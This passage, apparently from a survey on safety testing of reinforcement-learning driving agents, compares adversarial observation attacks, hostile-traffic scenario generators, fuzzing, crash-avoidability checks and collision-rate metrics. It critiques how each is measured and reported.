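$$\max_{x,\delta}\ \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t c_t\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat s_t=s_t+x_t\delta_t,\quad \|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon,\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t\le\Gamma.$$

The cost c is 1 for a collision, x is 1 on attacked steps and 0 on the others, and Γ is the maximum number of steps the adversary may attack in one episode. A PPO adversary observes the traffic, the action the agent is about to take and the number of attacks left. It outputs whether to attack or wait, and a target acceleration. If it attacks, FGSM or PGD searches for a perturbation that moves the agent's action towards the target.

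The next table gives collision rates over 100 episodes per condition, with the average number of attacked steps in brackets. PGD produced the perturbations.

| Agent | No attack | Random targets, every step | Learned targets, every step | Learned targets and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 39% (25.6) | 95% (18.4) | 96% (2.7) |
| SAC | 0% | 39% (25.8) | 79% (22.8) | 98% (3.4) |
| TD3 | 20% | 73% (22.9) | 99% (17.8) | 90% (2.1) |
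| FNI-RL | 2% | 38% (26.0) | 97% (17.1) | 89% (3.0) |

Fan and colleagues call the random-target method a "random attack", but it is much stronger than random noise because it picks a random acceleration and then uses the network's gradients to steer the agent towards that acceleration. A "random attack" in another study may be plain noise, in which case the crash rates are not comparable.

The SAC row also shows that a search can miss the strongest attack available to it. An adversary that attacks at every step can imitate a sparse one by targeting the agent's own action on the steps the sparse one would skip. The best every-step attack should therefore cause at least as many crashes as the best sparse attack, but its crash rate was 79%, compared with 98% for the sparse attack. With FGSM in place of PGD, the every-step attack reached 94%. Each result comes from a single adversary trained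 for only 12,000 steps, so the differences may be due to chance in training as well as to the methods.

Raising the cap had little effect on how often the adversary attacked. With caps from 5 to 10 steps, the adversary using FGSM against the FNI-RL agent attacked an average of 2.6 to 3.6 steps, and collision rates were 86% to 94%. One reason may be that a training episode ends as soon as the adversary uses its last attack. The adversary gets no credit for a crash that follows, which encourages it to keep an attack in reserve.

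The paper gives no value for ε. The results therefore show that timing matters, but not how large the false readings had to be.

### The attack-efficiency score

To compare attacks that differ in both collisions and attacked steps, Fan and colleagues combine the two numbers:

$$\mathrm{AE}=\mathrm{CR}\cdot e^{-k\cdot\mathrm{ANA}},\qquad k=0.05.$$

CR is the collision rate and ANA is the average number of attacked steps. For the SAC agent, the learned sparse attack scores 0.98 × e^(−0.05 × 3.38) = 0.83, while random targets score 0.11.

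With k = 0.05, each additional attacked step lowers the score by about 5%. This value of k isn't based on any property of driving or detection, but the conclusions depend on it. Against the SAC agent, the sparse attack scores 51% higher than the every-step attack if k is 0.01, 227% higher at 0.05 and more than 750% higher at 0.1. Against the TD3 agent, the ranking reverses if k is below about 0.006, and the every-step attack scores higher because it causes more collisions.

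The score also depends on the length of a time step, since halving that length would roughly double the number of attacked steps in the same attack. The collision rate and the number of attacked steps are more informative when reported side by side.

### Attacking several agents at once

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) compared attack objectives on teams of agents. When an attack misleads one member of a team, the others may compensate, as a driver brakes when another car merges badly. The paper's MinMax attack therefore assumes that the other agents will respond in whichever way reduces the harm most. Under that assumption, it chooses harmful target actions for the attacked agents, then searches for perturbations that produce those actions. The MinMax-C version tries to raise the estimated safety cost, and the MinMax-R version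 tries to raise the estimated reward.

The table gives the average safety cost per episode for a simulated robot hand controlled by six agents, three of them under attack at ε = 0.06. Each column is for a different training algorithm.

| Attack | MACPO | MAPPO-Lag | WCMASAC | HASAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 26.9 |
| Random noise | 128.8 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 46.9 |
| Maximal action difference | 97.6 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 39.7 |
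| Maximum reward | 117.9 | 9.4 | 15.8 | 46.7 |
| Maximum cost | 122.6 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 42.2 |
| MinMax-R | 122.5 | 12.9 | 23.6 | 50.1 |
| MinMax-C | 129.8 | 21.4 | 26.3 | 46.8 |

Against the MAPPO-Lag team, noise and MAD produced no violations, so a test with either one would have missed the weakness. Against the MACPO team, random noise was about as harmful as the best attack, since they differed by only one point and the standard deviations were more than 40. No objective was the strongest against all four teams, which is a good reason to run several. These results are safety costs on a robot hand and don't directly measure collision rates.

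Zhu and colleagues also found that a larger ε did not always do more harm. With two or three agents under attack, the damage peaked at an ε of about 0.06. The true worst case cannot become milder as ε grows, because a larger ε still allows every smaller perturbation. If collision rates fall as ε rises, the search is probably failing, and the tester should use more steps, more starting points or a different objective. The highest rate found at any smaller ε is also a lower bound on the worst-case rate at the larger one.

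### Letting a program search for the attack

A tester has to choose the type of attack, the number and size of its steps, and how often to restart it. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates these choices for agents with a learned world model. The program starts with settings that worked on similar tasks. A language model then proposes new settings based on the results so far, and the program tries each one in full episodes.

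The attacks were tested against the agent DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks. On Atari, the normalised drop in reward was 1.03, compared with 0.45 for random search over the same settings and 0.50 for another automated method. On the control tasks, the corresponding drops were 0.68, 0.35 and 0.32. The most successful type of attack differed between the two collections, so a tester who chose a single type in advance would have underestimated the damage on at least one of them.

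Two features of the method need to change for a crash test. The search treats ε as one of its settings, so part of its advantage may come from choosing larger values, and a fair test must hold ε constant. The program also scores each attack by lost reward and changed actions, with deductions for running time and variable results, so a slow attack that causes more crashes could score lower than a quick one.

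It is also unclear how much the borrowed settings and the feedback contribute. In a separate Atari comparison, the full program achieved a drop of 0.67, and a version without either achieved 0.62. A simple search over several types of attack may therefore capture much of the benefit.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

A defence can block the attack a tester happens to use without making the agent much safer. Fan, Jiang and colleagues tested simulated cars that had trained with adversarial or random perturbations. Under random noise, these cars had a safety cost of 15 or less, compared with 48 for an undefended car. The researchers' own attack still raised the safety cost to between 65 and 72, compared with 97 for the undefended car. On a drone task, the same kinds of training made agents more vulnerable to this attack.

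The best defence for the car penalised changes in action under attack and reduced the cost to 0.8. When the same attack had access to the defended agent's gradients, the cost rose to 7.5. That is still far below 97, but it is about nine times the first figure, so the test without those gradients overstated the defence.

If a defended agent uses memory, the adversary needs access to that memory. Venkatesh and colleagues studied an agent that keeps a list of the states it might be in, based on its past observations and actions. It chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome across that list. On a small grid, its average return was −159 against adversaries that knew only the true state, and −435 against adversaries that also received the list. The best perturbation for a given true state can depend on what the agent believes, which the first group of adversaries could not see. With no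 attack, the average return was even lower, at −687, because the agent was often too cautious to reach its goal.

The attack also has to account for every component between the observation and the executed action. For example, if a filter caps the speed after the policy chooses an action, an attack that uses only the policy's gradients may find changes that the filter cancels. When a component provides no useful gradient, an adversary trained by trial and error can still attack the whole system as a black box. If the defence adds randomness, the attack should average its gradients over many random draws.

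### Certified bounds

The harm an attack causes is a lower bound on the worst case, and certification provides an upper bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can do more than a stated amount of harm.

Suppose an agent estimates that waiting is worth 0.4 more than going, and that this margin is a linear function of the observation. If the absolute values of the function's weights add up to 6, a perturbation with ε = 0.05 can change the margin by at most 6 × 0.05 = 0.3, so the agent will wait whatever the attacker does. At ε = 0.07 the margin can change by 0.42, so waiting is no longer guaranteed. For a neural network, certification software calculates similar limits layer by layer, but it has to overestimate the perturbation's effect, and the overestimates accumulate.

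For a deterministic policy with discrete actions, we can bound the crash rate under attack by certifying individual actions, which means proving that the attack cannot change them. If every action in an episode is certified, the attacker cannot change that episode. The worst-case crash rate is therefore at most the clean crash rate plus the share of episodes with at least one uncertified action. If 99% of actions are certified, independently of one another, about 74% of 30-step episodes are fully certified, and the attack can add at most about 26 percentage points to the crash rate.

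Attack results and certificates can give very different pictures of an agent's robustness. In the 2020 paper, one defended agent kept a perfect score in the game Pong under ten-step PGD, but none of its actions had a certificate. These results don't show whether the agent is robust and the limits are too loose to prove it, or whether a better attack exists.

General formulas are looser still. Liu and colleagues show that perturbing a single step raises the expected safety cost by at most

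$$2L\varepsilon\,C\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where C is the largest cost of one step, p is the highest probability that any action leads straight to an unsafe state, and L limits how fast the action probabilities change with the observation. With C = 1, γ = 0.99 and Lε = 0.05, the limit is about 10. For collisions, of which an episode contains at most one, that is no limit at all. Zhu and colleagues derive a version for teams that grows with the square of the number of attacked agents, so it is nine times as high for three agents as for one. Measured damage need not grow as fast. Against the MAPPO-Lag team, MinMax-C caused a cost of 8.3 with one agent under attack and 21.4 with three.

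Everett, Lütjens and How use certified limits inside the agent. For each action, their method calculates the lowest value it could have across all true states consistent with the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest such value. They tested it on avoiding collisions with pedestrians. Venkatesh and colleagues' agent follows a similar rule but uses memory to narrow down the possible states. Even without an attack, this agent ran out of time in about 70% of episodes, because moving towards the goal nearly always looked dangerous in at least one possible state. A car that behaved like this at a left turn might never enter the junction, so it would have a collision rate of zero without completing the turn.

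## Generating dangerous traffic and checking that the crash was avoidable

The attacks described so far give the agent false observations in ordinary traffic. Testers also leave the observations accurate and search for traffic in which the agent crashes. They have to search because dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) puts the rate at about one per 30,000 miles, so an agent would have to drive about 30 million miles to meet a thousand.

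As agents get safer, they get into fewer dangerous situations, so the shortage gets worse. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives simulated traffic risky behaviour learned from records of human crashes.

A tester can search for crashes by varying the starting conditions, such as each vehicle's position, lane and speed, or by controlling hostile traffic during the episode, for example by making another car cut in or brake hard. This traffic often follows a policy trained to cause a crash. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods on a simulated two-lane highway. It trains one hostile car by reinforcement learning, then replays that car's actions from new starting conditions. A genetic algorithm chooses these conditions by repeatedly varying the most successful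 ones. With a limit of 4,000 test runs, this found 60% to 70% more valid failures than using the trained car alone. A failure counts as valid if the crash passes a set of rules about the hostile car's behaviour, described below.

### Crossing hostile traffic with false observations

A tester can vary hostile traffic and false observations independently.

| | True observations | Perturbed observations |
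|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary traffic** | Clean performance | Effect of false observations alone |
| **Hostile traffic** | Effect of hostile traffic alone | Both together |

Suppose an agent crashes in 2% of episodes in the first cell, 10% with perturbed observations and 12% in hostile traffic. If the two effects added up, it would crash in 20% of episodes in the fourth cell. A rate of 60% there would reveal a weakness that neither test could find alone, which is that the agent uses up the same safety margin to survive each problem.

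A small braking error can cause a crash that full braking would have avoided. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, random noise shifted the action of the study's own defended agent by up to 0.15. If actions run from −1 to 1, as in the related left-turn studies, that is a change of 1.1 m/s². Weakening full braking from 7.6 to 6.46 m/s² lengthens the stopping distance from 15 m/s by 2.6 metres, to 17.4 metres. This may not matter in light traffic, but if a hostile vehicle blocks the road 16 metres ahead, the agent's car hits it at 4.3 m/s instead of stopping in time.

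The grid is informative only if the agent survives some of the hostile traffic. *ScenePilot* (2026) generated traffic for an unprotected left turn in which a SAC agent crashed in 99% of episodes, a TD3 agent in 85% and a PPO agent in 83%. False observations could add at most one percentage point to the SAC agent's crash rate. A better design starts with hostile scenarios that the agent survives when its observations are true, then counts how many end in a crash when the observations are perturbed. The adversary that perturbs the observations should also be trained in hostile traffic, because an adversary trained only in ordinary traffic may miss the best opportunities to cause a crash.

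Testing an agent against one source of hostile traffic is rarely enough, because the agent may have learned to handle one generator's patterns without becoming safer in general. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests each agent in five environments, including recorded traffic and several scenario generators, because generated scenarios can be biased.

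### SafeBench

Before SafeBench, studies used different simulators, scenarios and measures, so their results were hard to compare. Xu and colleagues built a shared platform on CARLA with eight types of scenario, based on a list of common pre-crash situations from the US road safety agency NHTSA:

- a pedestrian or cyclist appears on a straight road;
- the same happens while the ego vehicle is turning;
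- the ego vehicle has to change lanes around a slow car;
- it has to pass an obstacle by using the oncoming lane;
- a crossing car runs a red light;
- the ego vehicle makes an unprotected left turn;
- it turns right with a crossing car in front;
- it meets a crossing car at an intersection without traffic lights.

Each type has ten routes, and four generators produce scenarios for every route. The collision rates below are averages over the eight types.

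| Generator | What it searches for | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | Starting positions of other road users | 48.9% | 78.9% |
| AdvSim | Changes to the paths of surrounding vehicles | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | Settings for rule-based scenarios | 67.0% | 77.3% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | Harmful paths that satisfy set constraints | 73.4% | 81.1% |

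The generators produced 3,140 scenarios. Xu and colleagues ran them all with four agents and kept the 2,352 in which at least two agents crashed.

SafeBench scores each agent on ten measures. The four safety measures are collisions, running red lights, running stop signs and distance driven off the road. The three task measures are staying on the route, completing it and the time taken. The three driving-style measures are acceleration, turning rate and lane invasions. The overall score is a weighted sum of all ten, and collisions carry about half the weight.

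A car that never moved and was never hit would get an overall score of about 0.90, because it would lose points only for completion and time. That is higher than the 0.848 the best agent scored in ordinary traffic, so the collision rate and the completion rate need to appear beside the overall score.

SAC had the highest score of the four main agents in ordinary traffic (0.833) but the lowest in the selected scenarios (0.497), where PPO had the highest (0.622). Collision rates in those scenarios ranged from 60.3% for PPO to 82.9% for SAC.

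Some of these collisions may have happened because the agents lacked information. The four agents observe only the distance to the next point on the route, their own forward and turning speeds, and a signal that a vehicle is in front, so they may not detect a crossing car until it is directly ahead. A PPO agent that also received a bird's-eye view of the traffic crashed in 41.6% of the scenarios.

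### What selection does to a crash rate

If a tester keeps only the scenarios in which at least two of four agents crash, the average collision rate in those runs must be at least 50%. Some of the increase in the collision rate is due to luck. If every scenario were equally hard and each agent had a 50% chance of crashing, about 69% of scenarios would pass the selection, and their average collision rate would be 64%. If the tester ran the same scenarios again, the rate would return to 50%.

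Scenario selection can also favour agents that were not used to select the scenarios. Xu and colleagues selected scenarios using agents with the four-number observation, which may partly explain why the agent with the bird's-eye view had a lower collision rate. A fair comparison would select scenarios with one group of agents and score a different group.

None of these percentages can be converted into crashes per mile without knowing how often each scenario occurs on real roads. If scenario i occurs $f_i$ times per mile and the agent crashes in it with probability $p_i$, then

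$$\text{crashes per mile}=\sum_i f_i\,p_i.$$

A test on generated scenarios estimates $p_i$ but not $f_i$. At a collision rate of 81.1%, a situation that occurs every 30,000 miles causes one crash per 37,000 miles, while a situation that occurs every 10 million miles causes one crash per 12.3 million miles.

### Fuzz testing three agents

Fuzz testing comes from software engineering, where a program is run on many automatically varied inputs to find some that make it fail. For an agent, the input is the starting condition of an episode. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on three tasks. The study used agents that rarely fail from random starts, because almost any method can find crashes in a poor agent.

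| | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rock a weak car back and forth until it climbs a hill | Walk on two legs over rough ground | Drive a route in town |
| What counts as a crash | Not reaching the goal in 200 steps | Falling within 300 steps | A collision, or not arriving in 200 steps |
| Clean failure rate | 1.1% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Starting values varied | 1 | 15 | 63 |

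Every MountainCar "crash" is a time-out, and the CARLA figure includes both time-outs and collisions. The 7.2% is therefore a failure rate rather than a collision rate.

The researchers ran each method five times, for 12 hours each time. The next table gives the average number of unique crashes, meaning those that differ in their starting input or the path that followed.

| Method | What guides the search | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
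|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Nothing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | Starts where small changes alter the reward sharply | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| CureFuzz | Unfamiliar situations | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| G-Model | Unusual starts from a generative model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Stopping runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |
| QDFuzz | Crashes with different behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |

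MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, but its lead over random testing on MountainCar was only 2%. Its lead on CARLA was much larger but less certain, because there were only five runs and the standard deviation between them was 55% of the average.

Random testing beat four of the five methods on the two simpler tasks, largely because it is fast. On BipedalWalker, it completed about 445,000 tests in the time SeqDivFuzz took to complete 7,400. QDFuzz was the most effective per test on that task, with 5.6% of its tests ending in a unique crash, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing.

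CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker in each of its five runs, the same as the number of starting inputs, possibly because it dropped each input after one crash. Kang and colleagues report that both CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran out of inputs within eight hours on this task, so their totals depend on how many inputs they had as well as how well they searched.

Kang and colleagues measured diversity by grouping similar starting inputs and, separately, similar paths to the crash. The table shows the average number of groups.

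| Method | BipedalWalker, inputs | BipedalWalker, paths | CARLA, inputs | CARLA, paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

On CARLA, MDPFuzz found almost twice as many crashes as random testing but fewer kinds of crash. SeqDivFuzz's results on BipedalWalker show that different starting inputs do not guarantee different crashes. The study's text describes SeqDivFuzz's crash behaviour on that task as the most diverse, but the score of 8 it cites is for inputs. On MountainCar, every method had two groups of paths and between 2.0 and 2.8 groups of inputs. No score in the study is below 2, which may be the smallest number the grouping method can return.

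The methods rarely found crashes from the same starting inputs, so a tester who runs only one method will miss many crashes. Kang and colleagues recommend pairing a fast method such as MDPFuzz with one that looks for variety, such as QDFuzz.

They also used the crashes to retrain the BipedalWalker agent. After the agent trained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more. Only training on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the count for all six methods, by 2% to 79.5%. As with defences against false observations, testing the agent with the same method that supplied its training examples overstates the improvement.

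Classifiers trained on crashes found by one method recognised crashes found by the other methods with at least 93% accuracy. The classifiers used the last 25 steps before each crash, when the robot may already have been falling, so a warning based on them could come too late.

### Was the crash avoidable?

Hostile traffic can easily cause crashes that no driver could have avoided, and these should not count against the agent. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes a generator whose cars drive into the ego vehicle's side from the next lane. After the generator was trained further with a reward for solvable scenarios, the share of scenarios with at least one way to avoid a crash rose to nearly 100%.

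Some generators have no such safeguard. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, choose the hostile car's path by multiplying three scores, for plausibility, smoothness and likelihood of collision. The collision score is higher for earlier crashes, which leave the agent less time to react. A path can therefore be chosen because the crash is hard to avoid, even if the path looks like normal driving.

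Kang and colleagues count a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeds from the same start. These second policies failed in 0% of random starts on MountainCar and BipedalWalker and 2.5% on CARLA. Success by the second policy is strong evidence that the task was possible. Its failure is only weak evidence that the task was impossible, because both policies may have the same weakness, in which case the check discards a real fault. The check may discard the most real faults in difficult situations, and it will discard more if the agent under test becomes better than the second policy.

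The check can also keep crashes that reveal little about the agent. A second policy that drives more slowly may never meet the hostile car, so its success does not show that the agent could have escaped once the danger appeared. Its success also does not show that the starting conditions could occur on a real road.

**Rules for the hostile car.** Humeniuk and colleagues instead ask whether the hostile car behaved acceptably before the crash. They discard the crash if that car cut in too close, braked too close in front of the agent, or accelerated while behind it in the same lane. For two cars in the same lane, the safe distance in metres is

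$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2\times 5}+0.2\,v_f+5,$$

where $v_f$ is the speed of the following car and $v_l$ that of the car in front, in metres per second. The formula assumes that both can brake at 5 m/s² and that the follower reacts in 0.2 seconds. If both drive at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, the safe distance is only 10 metres.

Suppose a hostile car cuts in 15 metres ahead at that speed and then brakes to a stop. A follower that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes equally hard loses 5 metres of the gap and stops in time. A driver who takes one second to react would need a 25-metre gap, and so crashes. This scenario is valid under the rules, which is reasonable for testing a fast computer but not for comparing it with a human driver.

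The rules can also discard real faults because they apply to the whole episode before the crash. If the agent recovers from a dangerous cut-in and makes an unrelated mistake ten seconds later, the earlier cut-in still excludes the crash. The rule about accelerating from behind has no distance condition, so it could exclude a crash because the hostile car sped up 100 metres behind the agent. The rules also don't account for whether the agent could have steered into an empty lane. They cover only two vehicles on a main highway, and Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated them on 50 hand-labelled scenarios.

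**A feasibility limit.** Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, try to prevent unavoidable crashes while generating the traffic. At each decision, the hostile car considers the 20 movements that a model of human driving rates as most likely, and picks the one that brings it closest to the ego vehicle. A second network steers it away from any movement that would leave the ego vehicle with no escape. That network estimates

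$$V^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_t h(s_t),$$

where h is −1 while the cars are more than 0.3 metres apart and 16 otherwise. The maximum finds the worst moment of the episode, and the minimum finds the best way for the ego vehicle to drive. If V* is zero or less, some way of driving keeps the cars apart throughout.

In scenes from Waymo's recordings, the hostile car hit an ego vehicle that followed its recorded path in 76.1% of cases. When a planner drove the ego vehicle instead, it solved 86.5% of the scenarios. Without the feasibility limit, the collision rate rose to 82.7% and the planner solved 52.7% of the scenarios. With a competing generator, ADV-BMT, the collision rate was 91.5% and the planner solved 32.4%. The limit therefore removed many scenarios that the planner could not solve, while reducing the collision rate only slightly. These collision rates are for a car that cannot react, so they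 do not show how often a driving agent would crash.

V* considers only the distance between the two cars, so the supposed escape may hit a third vehicle or leave the road. The network learned from 300,000 recorded interactions, and it may wrongly rule out a situation as unavoidable if the only escape is a manoeuvre missing from those recordings. The planner used to measure the solution rate had also driven in some of the recorded interactions. Its failures do not prove that a crash was unavoidable, since another planner might have succeeded.

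*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts a crash against the agent if a model of a careful and competent driver, a standard from UN Regulation 157, would have avoided it. The paper applies three reference driver models to the same set of crashes. Under these models, 88.7%, 79.7% and 97.1% of the crashes were avoidable. 73.8% were avoidable under all three, and only 2.2% were unavoidable under all three. The choice of model can change the share of crashes counted as avoidable by about 17 percentage points.

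The models mainly brake, which may be the wrong response when the other car comes from the side. At roundabouts, the share of crashes classed as avoidable using the main model fell to 57.5%. Steering might have prevented some of the remaining crashes.

A check can also count too many crashes as avoidable. If a program calculates the escape path using the whole episode, the ego vehicle may start to react before the attack begins. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, prevent this by holding the ego vehicle to its original path until the attack starts. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which counts a crash as avoidable if, at any instant, the car has 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop (18.8 metres at 15 m/s). Taken literally, almost any crash would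 meet this rule if the road was clear at the start of the episode. The paper itself describes the resulting rate as weak evidence.

Because the checks are wrong in different cases, a tester should apply at least two and report how many crashes each one excludes. Crashes that every reference driver also has belong in a separate group, since they may include both unavoidable crashes and ones that a better driver could have avoided.

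### Avoidability when the observations are false

In the fourth cell of the grid, where the traffic is hostile and the observations are perturbed, whether a crash was avoidable depends on whether a safe action existed and whether the agent had enough information to choose it. A reference driver with true observations can show only that a safe action existed. The agent's lack of information is the problem in Schott and colleagues' narrow bridge example.

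Here the reference can again be a second agent trained against the same attack. If that agent also crashes, repeating the scenario with a smaller perturbation budget shows how large the false readings must be before both agents fail.

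## Counting crashes and stating the uncertainty

The collision rate is the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle collides at least once. For N episodes,

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the ego vehicle touches another road user or an object at any point in episode i, and 0 otherwise.

Multiple collisions in one episode count as one because a single crash can lead to several logged collisions. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes three ways a simulator can handle an agent after contact: let it drive on, remove it or stop it. If the agent drives on, a scrape lasting ten steps may be logged as ten collisions. If it stops, other agents may hit it.

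### Per episode, per kilometre or per hour

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested agents on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes in which all other road users repeated their original movements. An agent trained only by driving among copies of itself caused a collision in 2.1% of episodes. An agent trained the same way, but with a penalty for straying from the style of 30 minutes of human driving, caused a collision in 0.7%.

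The first agent also drove faster. Its episodes lasted 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for agents trained with the penalty. If those averages apply here, the first agent caused about 20 collisions per hour of driving and the second about 4. That would make the first agent's collision rate five times the second's per hour, compared with three times per episode. Per kilometre, the rate is also about three times as high, because both agents drove the same routes.

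A crash rate per hour makes slow driving look safer than it is, because time spent waiting at a junction counts as crash-free time. A rate per episode suits a single manoeuvre such as the left turn, and a rate per kilometre suits longer routes of unequal length.

### Any collision, or only the agent's fault

Many studies count only collisions that the ego vehicle caused, because replayed cars follow a recording and can hit it from behind. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 656 episodes with replayed traffic and again with traffic that reacts. With reactive traffic, episodes with a collision that was not the ego vehicle's fault fell from 195 to 9. Episodes with an at-fault collision rose from 113 to 139, but this difference could be due to chance.

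The rules for assigning fault vary. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses those of the planning benchmark nuPlan, and Cornelisse and colleagues use those of another benchmark, NAVSIM. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) counts the ego vehicle as at fault for any contact at its front or side.

| Contact | Distelzweig and colleagues | Cornelisse and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* |
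|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle drives into a car ahead | At fault | At fault | At fault | At fault |
| Faster car hits it from behind | Only during a lane change | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Car hits its side while it is moving | Only during a lane change | Not at fault | At fault | At fault |
| Car hits its side while it is standing still | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault | At fault |

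These rules can discard crashes caused by a false observation. If the agent misjudges a gap and turns left, the oncoming car may hit its side. The agent would not be at fault under Cornelisse and colleagues' rule. It might not be at fault under Distelzweig and colleagues' rule either, because that rule counts a lane change only if the car overlaps two lanes and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 metres relative to its heading, and a turning car moves mostly along its heading. If the false observation makes the agent stop in the middle of the junction, the agent is not at fault under three of the four rules.

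An attack test should therefore count every collision and report at-fault collisions separately, because the two counts can rank agents in opposite orders. In Cornelisse and colleagues' test, a model called SMART, trained to imitate human drivers, collided in 4.4% of episodes and was at fault in 1.6%. The agent trained only with copies of itself collided less often (2.7%) but was at fault more often (2.1%).

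Some benchmarks also give partial credit for some collisions. *nuReasoning* (2026) scores an at-fault collision with a moving road user as 0 and one with a static object as 0.5. Ten collisions with static objects in 100 episodes then give the same average score, 0.95, as five with moving road users, so readers cannot work out the collision rate from the average score.

### Leaving the road and running out of time

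An episode can end when the car collides with something, leaves the road, reaches its destination or runs out of time. If the tester classifies each episode by whichever of these events comes first, the shares add up to 100%. A car that leaves the road and then hits a tree counts as a road departure under this rule, so the collision rate alone does not include that crash.

More road departures can offset a drop in collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues' agent with 30 minutes of human data collided in 2.0% of episodes and left the road in 1.4%. The agent without human data collided in 2.7% and left the road in 0.6%. If no episode contained both events, the first agent crashed or left the road in 3.4% of episodes and the second in 3.3%.

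A car that never moves may never cause a collision, so the collision rate should be reported with the success and time-out rates. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) added a reward for keeping clear of obstacles. The final collision rate was zero in all 30 training runs, compared with an average of 4.0% without the extra reward. But the agents reached their goal only 93.5% of the time, compared with about 99% without it, and they failed mostly at the far edge of the goal region.

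"Completion" and "success" can mean different things. Cornelisse and colleagues, like *DriveMind* (2025), count an episode as completed if the car reaches its goal, but as a success only if it also avoids collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues score an episode zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. A parked car would therefore score zero, compared with about 0.90 on SafeBench.

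The same table should include average speed, because a defended agent that drives very slowly through a junction may have few collisions and, if the time limit is generous, even a high success rate. *Sharpening the Spear* warns that constant attacks can make defences overly conservative.

### Clean, noisy and attacked

A test of observation attacks needs at least three collision rates: with no perturbation, under random noise, and under attack. The noise and the attack must have the same size limit, ε. The rate with no perturbation shows how often the agent crashes anyway, and the rate under noise shows how often it crashes when errors of that size are random.

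All three should use the same starting conditions and the same random events in the traffic. Reusing a seed (the number that starts a random number generator) does not guarantee this, because once the ego vehicle acts differently, the simulator may draw its random numbers in a different order and produce different traffic. Giving each vehicle its own stream of random numbers helps.

The difference between two rates can be stated in percentage points or as a relative change. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a safety filter cut the average collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69%. That is a fall of 7.5 percentage points, or 91.6% in relative terms.

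The choice matters when agents start from different clean rates. *REINS* (2026) compared its driving planner with another, Plan-R1, on a simulated highway with random errors in every observed variable. The size of the errors was proportional to each variable's standard deviation.

| Noise level | REINS collision rate | Plan-R1 collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67% | 12.83% |
| 2.5% | 5.92% | 13.71% |
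| 5% | 6.51% | 15.42% |
| 10% | 8.14% | 19.87% |

When noise increases from zero to 10%, the crash rates rise by 2.5 and 7.0 percentage points, so noise adds almost three times as many crashes for Plan-R1 as for the other. The relative increases, 44% and 55%, are much closer. The difference in points measures how many more episodes end in a crash, whereas the relative change becomes very large when the clean rate is near zero. For Mohan and colleagues' merging agent, for example, a rise from 1% to 69% is an increase of 6,800%. It is safest to report both rates and the difference in points.

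### Reading a curve of collision rate against ε

A plot of collision rate against ε shows more than the rate at a single ε or a summary such as the normalised area under the return curve. The plot should have one line for the attack and another for random noise, with an uncertainty interval at each point and a second scale that converts ε to metres or metres per second.

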